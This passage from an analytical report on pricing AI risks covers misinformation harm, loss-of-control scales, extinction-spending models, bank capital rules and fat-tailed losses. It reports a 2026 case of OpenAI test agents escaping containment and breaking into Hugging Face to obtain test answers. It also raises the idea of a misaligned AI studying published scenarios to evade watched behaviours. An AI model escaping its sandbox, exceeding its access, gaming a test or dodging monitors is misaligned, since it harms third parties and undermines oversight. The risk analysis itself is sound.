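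Damage to public knowledge and trust can also distort the judgments that analysts use to price it, whereas an oil spill does not make the public worse at valuing a coastline. Arrow and colleagues warned that survey respondents who distrust the information they are given end up answering a different question from the one the researchers asked, and AI-driven deception could make such distrust common. In the headline experiment, people who trusted fact-checkers were better at recognising false news, so the people who most need fact-checking may be the least willing to pay for it.

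If half the households willing to pay for the South Korean fact-checking system came to believe that fact-checkers lie, its measured value would fall from $104 million a year to $52 million, even though the damage to public knowledge had grown. Relying on experts or courts instead of the public reduces this problem, but they too depend on news, research and testimony that AI can distort.

### When a rough range is enough

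Carson replies to such objections that refusing to price a harm has consequences too. Leaving a harm out of a cost-benefit analysis amounts to valuing it at zero, and banning the activity that causes it implies that preventing the harm is worth any amount of money. The survey after the Exxon Valdez spill was imprecise, but $3 billion was much closer to the public's loss than $4 million. Exxon settled for about $3 billion. The US Coast Guard adopted a version of the prevention plan described in the survey, and Carson reports that the escort tugs have since taken control of several tankers in trouble.

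A lower bound can be enough to justify a safeguard. Suppose a $500 million programme would have prevented half of the $2 billion in hospital costs from COVID-19 misinformation. It would have saved $1 billion, twice its cost. A government could have approved it without pricing deaths or loss of trust. This reasoning holds only if false news caused every cost in the total, which is why the $78 billion figure cannot serve as a lower bound.

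Lower bounds on losses also give lower bounds on the risk measures. If an analyst replaces every loss in a distribution with a lower bound and leaves the probabilities unchanged, the resulting VaR and ES cannot be higher than the true ones. A regulator could then say a developer needs at least a certain amount of capital, but not how much would be enough. The regulator also could not use these bounds to rank two AI systems, because one with a lower bound of $2 billion might do more damage than one with a lower bound of $5 billion.

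A lower bound may also fail to show whether a harm passes a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The $2 billion in hospital costs from COVID-19 misinformation is far below the dollar threshold, so it cannot show whether the full economic damage reaches that threshold. The estimated 45,000 deaths pass the threshold for deaths and injuries, which does not require pricing either the deaths or the damage to trust.

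## Can loss of human control over AI be priced?

People could lose control of an AI system for a few days, permanently, or in a way that kills everyone. An analyst can add up the financial costs of a short incident, as with any cyberattack, and can at least count the deaths in an extinction. A permanent loss of control that left most people alive might give the analyst no financial costs or deaths to count.

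Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, tried to place loss-of-control events on a single dollar scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios, and could estimate a cost for 12 of them, from $30 billion to about $550 trillion. They call an event below about $1.4 billion a "deviation", using a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control is above that threshold, but people can still contain it. "Strict" loss of control, such as human extinction, is at the top of the scale. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain.

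### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They gained access to five customer datasets, but the company found no damage to its other customer-facing services.

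The direct cost of the break-in was small. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing power to investigate, most likely about $7 million. Hugging Face's chief executive also asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power. He wanted it for building cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, so the figure does not measure the damage. Even counted in full, the two amounts would total less than a tenth of the $1.4 billion threshold, and the break-in would rank as a deviation.

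OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. A warning matters because it changes the estimated probability of something worse. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that developers' controls are sound and a 10% chance that they are weak. Sound controls leave a 0.01% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and weak ones leave a 1% chance. The expected loss is then $1.09 billion a year. If a break-in like this one has a 5% chance of happening in a year with sound controls and a 50% chance with weak ones, then after seeing it the regulator should believe that

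probability of weak controls = (10% × 50%) / (10% × 50% + 90% × 5%) ≈ 53%

The expected loss rises to about $5.3 billion a year. The increase of $4.2 billion is about 600 times the $7 million cost of the investigation.

The break-in did not cause that $4.2 billion, because the risk already existed. The amount should therefore be reflected in the probabilities of a loss distribution, not counted as a loss. An analyst who fitted a frequency-severity model to past costs would record the break-in only as one more event costing about $7 million. If earlier recorded losses were larger on average, adding it would lower the estimated average loss.

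The size of the update depends on why the incident happened. The Next Web reported that some security researchers blamed OpenAI for setting up the test environment badly. If such a mistake were equally likely with sound and weak controls, the regulator's estimate would stay at 10%. The number of incidents also matters. California's November 2026 complaint against OpenAI says the company acknowledged losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. On those figures, a database of public reports would miss most of them.

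OpenAI's later spending is also a poor measure of the harm. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a partial pause in training and new safeguards that increase the computing needed for some training by about 20%. OpenAI said the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. They are also precautions, which reduce future losses if they work.

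### Jones's model of extinction risk

Economists start from what people would pay to avoid extinction, because there are no past losses from it to record. Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

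In his model, a typical person has income y and spends x of it on reducing a one-time risk of extinction, δ(x), at the end of a period of about ten years. She consumes the rest, c = y − x, and chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is her utility from consumption now, V is her utility from the rest of her life if humanity survives, and β discounts the future. She should increase her spending until one more dollar costs her as much utility as it gains her through lower risk:

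u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Let s be the share of income she spends on reducing the risk. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v = βV / (u′(c) × c) is the value of her remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses a VSL of $10 million and yearly consumption of $56,000, which makes v about 180. With a 1% risk and a deliberately low η of 0.01,

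0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

so spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

The full model adds a formula for how spending reduces the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk of extinction is δ₀ if nothing is spent. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones also lowers the value of life to $7.5 million, because the average American will have about 30 years left to live when the risk arrives, rather than about 40. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

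That is almost nine times the rough estimate, mainly because spending is far more effective in the full model, where η is 0.275 at the best budget. Nobody has measured η for AI safety. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly budget, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
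| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |

Very effective spending lowers the best budget, because less money then achieves most of the possible reduction.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from 0% to 2%, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs, either because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

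The return on the first dollar spent helps explain the zeros. With the baseline values, that dollar buys about $4.20 worth of lower risk. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would buy only 42 cents' worth, so the best budget would be zero.

### Is extinction the sum of all deaths?

Jones values extinction by adding up individual lives. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, objects that society may not value it that way. The value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from situations such as car safety, where most people survive whatever happens. She looks at what the United States has spent on defending the Earth against asteroids for evidence of how society values preventing extinction.

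She puts the yearly risk of an asteroid collision that destroys the United States or a substantial part of it at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that US programmes have halved it. Over ten years that reduces the probability by 0.000012. With 340 million Americans and a generous cost estimate of $3 billion,

implied value per life = $3 billion / (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $0.75 million

Chevalier's figure is a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. If Jones's baseline used it, the first dollar spent would again buy a reduction in risk worth only 42 cents, and the best budget would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

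The asteroid figure is uncertain. About two-fifths of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, but Chevalier's calculation treats such a strike on the United States as if it killed every American. Leaving those asteroids out would raise the implied value to about $1.2 million. Government spending may also be low because people understand small probabilities poorly, and it may be less than they would want to pay if they understood the risk. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

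*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives another reason why extinction differs from many separate deaths. People can partly offset their own mortality by having children, but extinction rules that out. In the paper's model, a higher risk of extinction therefore makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in preventing it. If people behave this way, a price based on their willingness to pay could fall as the danger grows.

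Analysts who multiply a value per life by the number of people disagree about the value. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the fear that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth, discusses Judge Richard Posner's figure of $50,000 per life. Posner expected that as a risk becomes tiny, the amount people will pay to avoid it falls faster than its probability. The article instead uses $5 million, on the grounds that a life is worth the same however unlikely its loss is. For today's 8.2 billion people, these values give $410 trillion and $41 quadrillion. Posner's argument concerns minuscule risks, so it offers little support for using $50,000 when the risk is 1%.

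### Free riding and Gans's reply

Jones assumes that one typical person decides for everyone, but governments decide separately. Chevalier points out that a country that pays to reduce extinction risk protects the whole world, so other countries can benefit without contributing. They might even respond to American limits on AI by taking more risks.

Suppose Jones's baseline applied to a world of ten equally rich countries. If they acted together, their best budget for reducing extinction risk would be 15.8% of GDP. If each acted alone, its citizens would receive only a tenth of the benefit of each dollar it spent, or 42 cents, so its best budget would be zero. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones described a similar problem among AI companies, each of which may think that slowing down alone would achieve little. A single country's or company's willingness to pay is therefore a poor guide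 to how bad extinction would be.

The economist Joshua Gans replied to both Jones and Chevalier that there is a practical obstacle beyond the argument over the value of a life. He argued that the only method known to work is to slow AI development dramatically, and that AI's economic value is too high for that to happen. If he is right, the cost of safety is mostly the lost benefits of AI, which Jones's x does not include. OpenAI has since paused some of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August 2026 it was still holding back its largest planned training runs of one type.

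Gans then used the same economic value to argue that the risk is lower than many people fear. A superintelligent AI would have reason to kill people if they threatened its existence, but people are unlikely to threaten something so valuable to them. This argument addresses only one motive, self-preservation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers and had not been threatened. Gans considers misuse by malicious people a more pressing danger.

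### A prevention budget and a loss figure

Jones's 15.8% is a budget for prevention. Measuring risk also requires the size of the loss, which in his model is $7.5 million for each of 340 million Americans, or about $2.6 quadrillion. The budget can change even when the risk before any spending does not. If spending a year's GDP removed only 20% of the removable risk instead of half, the best budget would fall from 15.8% to 7.2%, but extinction without any spending would be just as likely and just as bad. With an initial risk of 0.1%, the best budget would be zero, but the expected loss over the decade would still be $2.6 trillion. A regulator who used the budget to measure risk would therefore record zero risk for a danger that nobody knows how to reduce.

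The loss figure can go into the usual formulas. A 1% risk over ten years is about 0.1% a year, so the yearly 99% VaR is zero and the 99% ES is about $255 trillion, roughly eight times US GDP. No developer could hold that much capital. Capital also pays for losses only after they occur, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate. As with epidemics, the expected loss is more useful, because a government can use it to compare safeguards.

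### Counting future generations

These figures count only people alive today. Jones also considers a case that includes one future generation, as large as the present population, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today. Including that generation raises the best budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the average in his simulations from 8.1% to 18.4%.

The last two budgets in the next table come from solving his equation for more generations. The loss column uses $7.5 million for each American alive today and $20 million for each future one.

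| Future generations counted | Best yearly budget, share of GDP | Loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | $2.6 quadrillion |
| 1 | 29.5% | $9.4 quadrillion |
| 10 | About 49% | $71 quadrillion |
| 1,000 | About 83% | $6,800 quadrillion |

The budget must stay below 100% because people alive today need food, but the loss has no such limit. The expected loss and expected shortfall (ES) therefore depend almost entirely on how many future people the analyst counts.

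Discounting can keep the total finite. If a new generation arrives every 30 years forever, and each year counts 3% less than the year before, all future generations together count as about 0.7 of one generation. If each year counts only 0.1% less, they count as about 33 generations. Economists disagree about the right rate for such long periods, and some philosophers reject any discount on future lives.

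Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments should not base policy on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the distant future. Longtermists have used this view to argue for preventing catastrophes, but it would also demand extreme sacrifices from people today. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention than governments do. Using it to set a prevention budget avoids much of the dispute about future generations, but it doesn't settle the size of the loss, because leaving future people out values their lives at zero.

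### Lasting loss of control without mass death

People could also survive but permanently lose the ability to decide what happens to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this outcome as separate from extinction. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari asks whether Jones's model should include catastrophes that do not end in death, such as an extreme concentration of economic and political power.

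Economic output could rise even if humans lost control over AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a future in which people struggle to afford necessities within an apparently wealthy economy, because AI systems use land, energy and other resources more profitably. Suppose output grows from $30 trillion to $90 trillion a year while people's own consumption falls from $20 trillion to $5 trillion. An analyst would record a gain of $60 trillion a year if they measured GDP, but a loss of $15 trillion a year if they measured people's consumption.

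Consumption is the better measure here, but it still fails if the AI systems treat people well. People could then consume more than they do today while having no say in how they are governed, and the recorded loss would be negative. Stix and colleagues' scale has a similar weakness because it uses economic impact to measure both an event's severity and its duration, so a permanent change with little economic impact would rank as minor.

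Loss of control would also change what prices reflect. Today the price of electricity partly reflects how much people want it and can pay for it. If AI systems did most of the buying, prices would mainly reflect what those systems needed. An analyst could avoid this by valuing everything at today's prices, as economists do when they adjust GDP for inflation. That works for food and housing, but votes and the power to correct a government's mistakes have no market price today. Expressing a permanent yearly loss as a single sum is also difficult because the result depends on the discount rate. The $15 trillion a year is worth $375 trillion at a rate of 4% and $750 trillion at 2%. Analysts often take such rates from bond markets, which rely on governments and courts that might no longer function.

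People can still say what they would pay now, while money has value, to make this future less likely. If each American would pay $200 to reduce its probability by 0.1 percentage points, the implied loss is $200,000 per person, or $68 trillion in total. Like the VSL, this rate holds only for small changes in risk. Economists would also have to estimate it from surveys rather than from wages or prices, because nobody can buy a personal exemption from a worldwide loss of control. The answers would depend heavily on whether the survey described life under AI rule as comfortable or desperate.

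A price obtained this way could help a government decide how much to spend on prevention, but capital would still not be a useful safeguard. A developer would hold its capital in assets such as bank deposits and government bonds, which have value only while banks and governments honour them. A lasting loss of control could make those assets worthless when the developer needed them.

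## Can a loss distribution be estimated for events with little or no history?

Even if everyone agreed on a price for every harm, a loss distribution would still need a probability for each loss, and the worst AI harms have no past cases from which to estimate one. Banks faced a milder version of this problem when they had to measure the risk of frauds, lawsuits and system failures larger than almost any they had suffered.

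### How banks modelled operational losses

Under Basel II's advanced measurement approach, a bank could use its own model to calculate the capital it needed for these operational risks, if its supervisor approved. The capital had to cover a year's losses at a 99.9% confidence level, the same standard as for loans.

Banks combined four kinds of information. They recorded their own losses, at first for at least three years and later for at least five. They added losses at other banks, to include kinds of disasters they had avoided. They asked managers and other experts to estimate the frequency and cost of rare scenarios, such as a trader hiding enormous losses. Finally, they adjusted for current conditions, such as the quality of their controls.

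Most then used a frequency-severity model, which requires extrapolating far beyond the data. Suppose a bank records 100 losses a year. The largest losses are so much bigger than the rest that one loss usually accounts for most of the total in a disastrous year, so the 99.9% VaR is roughly the loss that occurs once in 1,000 years, or once in 100,000 losses. After five years, the bank has 500 losses from which to estimate it.

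Suppose also that the median loss is $100,000 and that the logarithms of the losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The one-in-100,000 loss is then

$100,000 × e^(2 × 4.265) ≈ $506 million

where 4.265 is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds once in 100,000 draws. Even if the bank has chosen the right type of distribution, 500 losses leave a 95% confidence interval of about $290 million to $880 million.

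The bank may also have chosen the wrong type of distribution. In this example one loss in 100 exceeds $10.5 million, so the bank has only about five losses above that amount. Those five would also fit a distribution in which, above $10.5 million, a loss 100 times larger is 1,000 times rarer. The one-in-100,000 loss would then be $1.05 billion, about twice the first estimate.

Two banks with identical records could therefore report very different risks. They could also disagree about how much weight to give the experts' scenarios, or about how often large losses in different parts of a bank would coincide.

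Basel II left reputational risk out of these calculations and described it as not easily measurable. The loss when customers leave a bank after a scandal is harder to measure than a legal settlement, which has a date and an amount, because it consists of profits the bank never earns and some of those customers might have left anyway. Measuring the harm when AI damages public trust raises the same difficulty for a whole society.

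### Why Basel replaced the models with a formula

The Basel Committee's consultation paper *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing the internal models. Supervisors had found that the models were complex and that banks built them in too many different ways. The results were hard to compare, which had weakened confidence in banks' capital ratios. Few people seem to have defended the existing system. The Committee's secretary general, Bill Coen, said views on it "largely converge", according to Risk.net's *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*.

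The Committee settled on a replacement in December 2017:

capital = business component × loss multiplier

loss multiplier = ln[e − 1 + (15 × average yearly losses / business component)^0.8]

The business component is 12% of the first €1 billion of a measure of the bank's income and activity, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. If a bank's measure is €10 billion, its business component is €1.47 billion. If its losses have averaged €98 million a year over the past decade, the multiplier is 1 and the bank needs €1.47 billion of capital. With twice those losses it needs about €1.82 billion, and with no losses about €0.8 billion.

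Two banks with the same accounts and loss records now get the same result. However, the formula contains no probabilities, so the result doesn't show how likely a bank is to lose more than its capital.

Before the Committee made its decision, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, argued that the proposed formula was unstable and insensitive to risk. They also found that it was not subadditive, which means that a merged bank could need more capital than its parts needed separately. The final version has the same defect. Two banks that each have €1 billion of activity need €240 million of capital in total, but if they merge they need €270 million. Peters and colleagues wanted to keep the internal models and standardise how banks built them.

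US rules still include internal models for operational risk. The largest banks calculate their capital under two frameworks and must meet the stricter result, according to *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. In March 2026, US regulators proposed a single framework for these banks, which the law firm Orrick (2026) describes as those with at least $700 billion in assets. Under the proposal, their operational risk capital would depend on their volume of business.

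The same proposal would keep internal models for market risk and replace VaR with ES, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Banks get new market price data every trading day, while very large operational losses are rare. The rules were not yet final in early December 2026. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision expected a vote that month, according to Schroeder's *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (2026), and Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026) gave the date as 10 December.

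### Why nobody can check a 99.9% yearly figure

Backtesting, which compares a model's past forecasts with what happened, works well for a one-day 99% VaR. If the model is right, losses should exceed the VaR on two or three trading days a year. If the true rate is 5%, they should exceed it on about 12, so a year of data is usually enough to show that the model is wrong.

Each year provides only one test of a yearly VaR figure. If a 99.9% yearly VaR is correct, the chance of ten years without a breach is 99%. If the true probability of a breach is ten times higher, that chance is still 90%. Ten years without a breach are therefore almost no evidence that the figure is right. A breach would be much stronger evidence that it is wrong, but the bank would already have suffered the loss.

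How long would the record have to be? After n independent trials without a failure, an analyst can be confident at level c that the failure rate is below

1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

Srivastava (2026) presents *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, and calculates that it takes 2,995 trials without an event to show with 95% confidence that the event's rate is below 0.1%. If each trial is a year, that requires 2,995 years of data. Combining one year's results from 3,000 banks would not solve the problem, because a financial crisis can hit many banks at once, so their results would not be independent.

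AI developers can run 2,995 test tasks quickly, but these tests only measure the failure rate per task. An AI agent that performs 10,000 tasks a day could have a failure rate just under 0.1% and still fail almost ten times a day. Showing that it fails less than once a year on average would take about 11 million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, including criminals' efforts to exploit the agent and the unusual circumstances in which the worst failures occur.

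AI systems also change too quickly to build up a long record. Srivastava proposes that developers list the components each piece of evidence depends on, such as the model, its tools and its permissions. A major change to a critical component would invalidate the evidence by default. A developer that replaces its model every three months would never have a full year of data on the same system. An analyst could combine data from several versions, but only by assuming that the new model is about as dangerous as the old ones, which is often what the analyst is trying to find out.

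### Dark Speculation

If the historical record is too short, analysts can supplement it with hypothetical events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a regular process in which one group writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each.

Their precedent is an exercise the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. One scenario describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and specifies the wind speed and direction. Insurers estimate what they would pay for property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has happened, but the details let insurers work out which customers it would affect.

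Carpenter and colleagues describe total risk with an equation that combines gradual change and sudden losses:

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t))

The first term is a steady trend and the second is ordinary random variation. The terms in brackets are the losses from catastrophes, where N(t) is the number that have occurred by time t. Catastrophes occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, however long it has been since the last one. If their average cost is ξ, the expected loss from them is λξ a year. The estimate excludes gradual losses by design.

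For events that have happened, an analyst can estimate the annual rate λ by dividing the number of events by the number of years. One incident in ten years gives 0.1 a year, with a standard error of √(0.1/10) = 0.1, which is as large as the estimate.

The paper divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. It warns against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of treating the worst event so far as the worst possible. Writing a scenario for an event nobody had imagined allows underwriters to estimate it.

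Here is a made-up example of the result.

| Event | Average frequency | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed incident | Once in 10 years | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Imagined infrastructure attack | Once in 200 years | $50 billion | $250 million |
| Imagined epidemic | Once in 10,000 years | $2 trillion | $200 million |

The total is $550 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare such a total with the estimate of an analyst who does not write scenarios but has probability π of thinking of each one anyway. On average, that analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ for each imagined event. If π is 20%, the analyst's estimate here averages $190 million, which is $360 million too low.

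The comparison treats the underwriters' estimates as correct, so it can show how much an analyst loses by ignoring real risks, but not whether the underwriters have estimated those risks well. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined event offers no "reality check". When they add errors to their model, they assume that overestimates and underestimates of the losses cancel out on average, but underwriters who share a mistaken belief about AI would tend to err in the same direction.

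Estimating a probability is also harder than estimating a loss, and the Treasury exercise requires mainly loss estimates. A bomb at one street corner at 11 a.m. on a named day has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters would have to estimate the probability of any similar attack. They would then have to make sure that no attack was counted in two scenarios.

VaR can also change sharply with the number of scenarios the writers had time to produce, even though the actual risk is the same. In the example, the 99% VaR is $1 billion if the events are independent. Adding another $50 billion scenario with a frequency of once in 200 years raises it to $50 billion.

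Separating writers from underwriters is meant to prevent exaggeration. A writer's job is to produce a detailed and frightening story, and an underwriter who had no part in writing it is freer to call it very unlikely. This works only if the underwriters are less alarmed than the writers. If they also overestimate the risk of a catastrophe, the process could lead a regulator to ban a system without good reason.

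Carpenter and colleagues list other weaknesses. Their model treats each event as independent, but real attacks often come in clusters, for example after criminals discover a new method. Published scenarios might give attackers ideas. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might also learn from them which behaviours people are watching for and choose others. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, though this would make it harder for outsiders to check them.

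The unimagined events remain outside the total however many scenarios people write. A long list could even make analysts overconfident, because it looks complete.

### What nuclear regulators gained from contested numbers

Nuclear regulators also had to estimate the probability of disasters before they had much experience of them. They had once argued that physical barriers would contain the radiation even in the worst accident. By 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to show that meltdowns were unlikely enough.

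In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to estimate the probability of severe reactor accidents. Its analysts divided accidents into sequences of equipment failures and human errors, much as SaferAI later divided cyberattacks into stages. Critics attacked the results, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for part of the study.

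The study had nevertheless found that seemingly minor events, such as small leaks and operators' mistakes, contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that regulators had focused on. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The study's probabilities were open to dispute, but estimating them had drawn attention to the kind of accident that later happened.

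The method also forced plant operators to write down assumptions they had never stated, which allowed other people to challenge them. Regulators later adopted a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of operation per reactor.

Operating experience provides a rough check on a figure of that size. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years combined, so a rate of one per 10,000 years would imply about two accidents with severe core damage. There have been at least five, including three at Fukushima in 2011 that followed the same tsunami. Most of these accidents happened outside the US, so they are not a fair test of the US benchmark, but Fukushima shows the danger of treating failures as independent.

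The nuclear precedent is a good reason to attempt the estimates, but a weaker reason to trust them. Engineers design a reactor from pumps, valves and pipes, many of which have failure records. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that AI developers have no comparable blueprint, because a model's internal workings come from training and not from a design. An analyst therefore cannot calculate the probability that a model will act dangerously from the known failure rates of its parts.

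Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, still favour risk models that developers update as evidence arrives. They looked at five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each required firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events as well as estimates of probability. They recommend the same combination for AI, but concede that developers cannot yet give strong guarantees about systems they do not fully understand.

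### Stating a loss without a probability

An analyst who cannot defend a probability can still ask whether a firm would survive a particular disaster. Srivastava uses the term "stressed loss" for the loss in a severe but plausible scenario whose assumptions the analyst lists. In R-BED, analysts calculate VaR and ES only if they have a defensible loss distribution. Otherwise they report stress scenarios and any bounds the evidence supports, rather than invent a figure for the tail.

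Suppose an AI agent can issue up to 500 refunds an hour, each of up to $200, without approval. If criminals trick it into paying them the maximum and staff notice after eight hours, the company loses $800,000. If the same fault also disables the monitoring system and nobody notices for three days, the company loses $7.2 million. A company that can afford to lose only $5 million can tell, without estimating how likely the fraud is, that it needs a lower limit or a separate monitoring system.

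R-BED requires at least one such scenario for every severe or irreversible harm on a system's list, and for any system with authority to act on a large scale, even when the expected loss is low. If the scenario is missing, the developer must treat its ability to withstand the loss as unresolved. Srivastava presents the framework as a proposal and has not tested whether it improves decisions.

Bank supervisors already use this approach. The Federal Reserve regularly calculates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and the results help determine the banks' capital requirements. The results depend heavily on the chosen scenario and on the models that convert it into losses. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to seek public comment on the scenarios and models every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress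 test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

A stress scenario is most useful when the firm could survive the loss after making some changes. If a catastrophe would cost ten times what the developer owns, the scenario shows only that the regulator has to rely on prevention. How much to spend on prevention depends on the catastrophe's probability, which the scenario does not include. Choosing which scenarios are plausible enough to test also requires a rough judgment about probability. Every developer would fail a test that included human extinction, but leaving it out would mean treating its risk as negligible.

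## What happens to the measures when the largest losses dominate?

Possible losses from AI range from $812 for a chatbot's mistake about a fare to quadrillions of dollars for human extinction. When losses vary this widely, the rarest ones can determine the average. An analyst who is unsure about them is then just as unsure about the expected loss and the expected shortfall (ES).

### Fat tails and the tail index

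A loss distribution has a fat tail if the probability of a loss falls so slowly as its size increases that extreme losses can dominate the average. For example, the richest person in a city can noticeably raise its average wealth, while the tallest person barely changes its average height.

The standard model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, review its use for catastrophes, bank losses and insurance. If m is the smallest possible loss, then for any larger amount x

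P(loss > x) = (m / x)^τ

The tail index τ measures how fast the probability of large losses falls. A loss ten times larger is 10^τ times rarer, or 100 times rarer if τ is 2 but only 6.3 times rarer if τ is 0.8.

The average is finite only if the index τ is above 1. We can see this by dividing the possible losses into bands of $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on. Losses in each band are ten times larger than those in the band below and 10^τ times rarer, so each band adds 10^(1 − τ) times as much to the average. If τ is 2, each band adds a tenth as much as the one below, and the total quickly approaches a finite value. If τ is 0.8, each band adds about 1.6 times as much, so the total grows without limit.

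### The same distribution with different caps

Suppose that the yearly loss from some AI harm is at least $1 million and follows a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.8. The 99.9% value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that only one year in 1,000 exceeds:

VaR = $1 million × 1,000^(1/0.8) ≈ $5.6 billion

No real loss is infinite, so suppose also that there is a cap, and that any loss that would have been larger counts as equal to the cap. If both amounts are in millions of dollars,

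average loss = 5 × cap^0.2 − 4

| Cap on the loss | Average loss | 99.9% VaR | 99.9% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $75 million | $5.6 billion | $57 billion |
| $10 trillion | $122 million | $5.6 billion | $103 billion |
| $100 trillion | $195 million | $5.6 billion | $177 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | $311 million | $5.6 billion | $293 billion |
| No cap | Infinite | $5.6 billion | Infinite |

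Raising the cap from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion changes the loss in only one year in 63,000, but it multiplies the average by four and the ES by five. With an index of 2, the average would be $2 million and the ES $63 million at every cap in the table.

VaR does not change with the cap because it does not measure the size of losses in the tail, which is also why the Basel Committee stopped using it for market risk. Chen and Wang point out that VaR is always finite, while ES can be infinite and is then not very useful.

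Both measures also depend on how the analyst imposes the cap. If she discards losses above $1 trillion instead of counting them as $1 trillion, the average falls from $75 million to $59 million and the ES from $57 billion to $41 billion. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, report that in their experience different methods of making such corrections often give very different answers.

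Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because it can miss the largest losses. A simulation of 100,000 years has a 78% chance of containing no loss above $10 trillion. In that case, the simulated average would be the same whether the cap was $10 trillion or $1,000 trillion, although the true averages are $122 million and $311 million. With no cap, the simulated average would tend to keep rising as more years were simulated. Simulating 10,000 times as many years would typically give an average about ten times as high.

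### Tail indices of past losses

Researchers have estimated indices below 1 for many kinds of loss, and Chen and Wang collect these estimates.

| Type of loss | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
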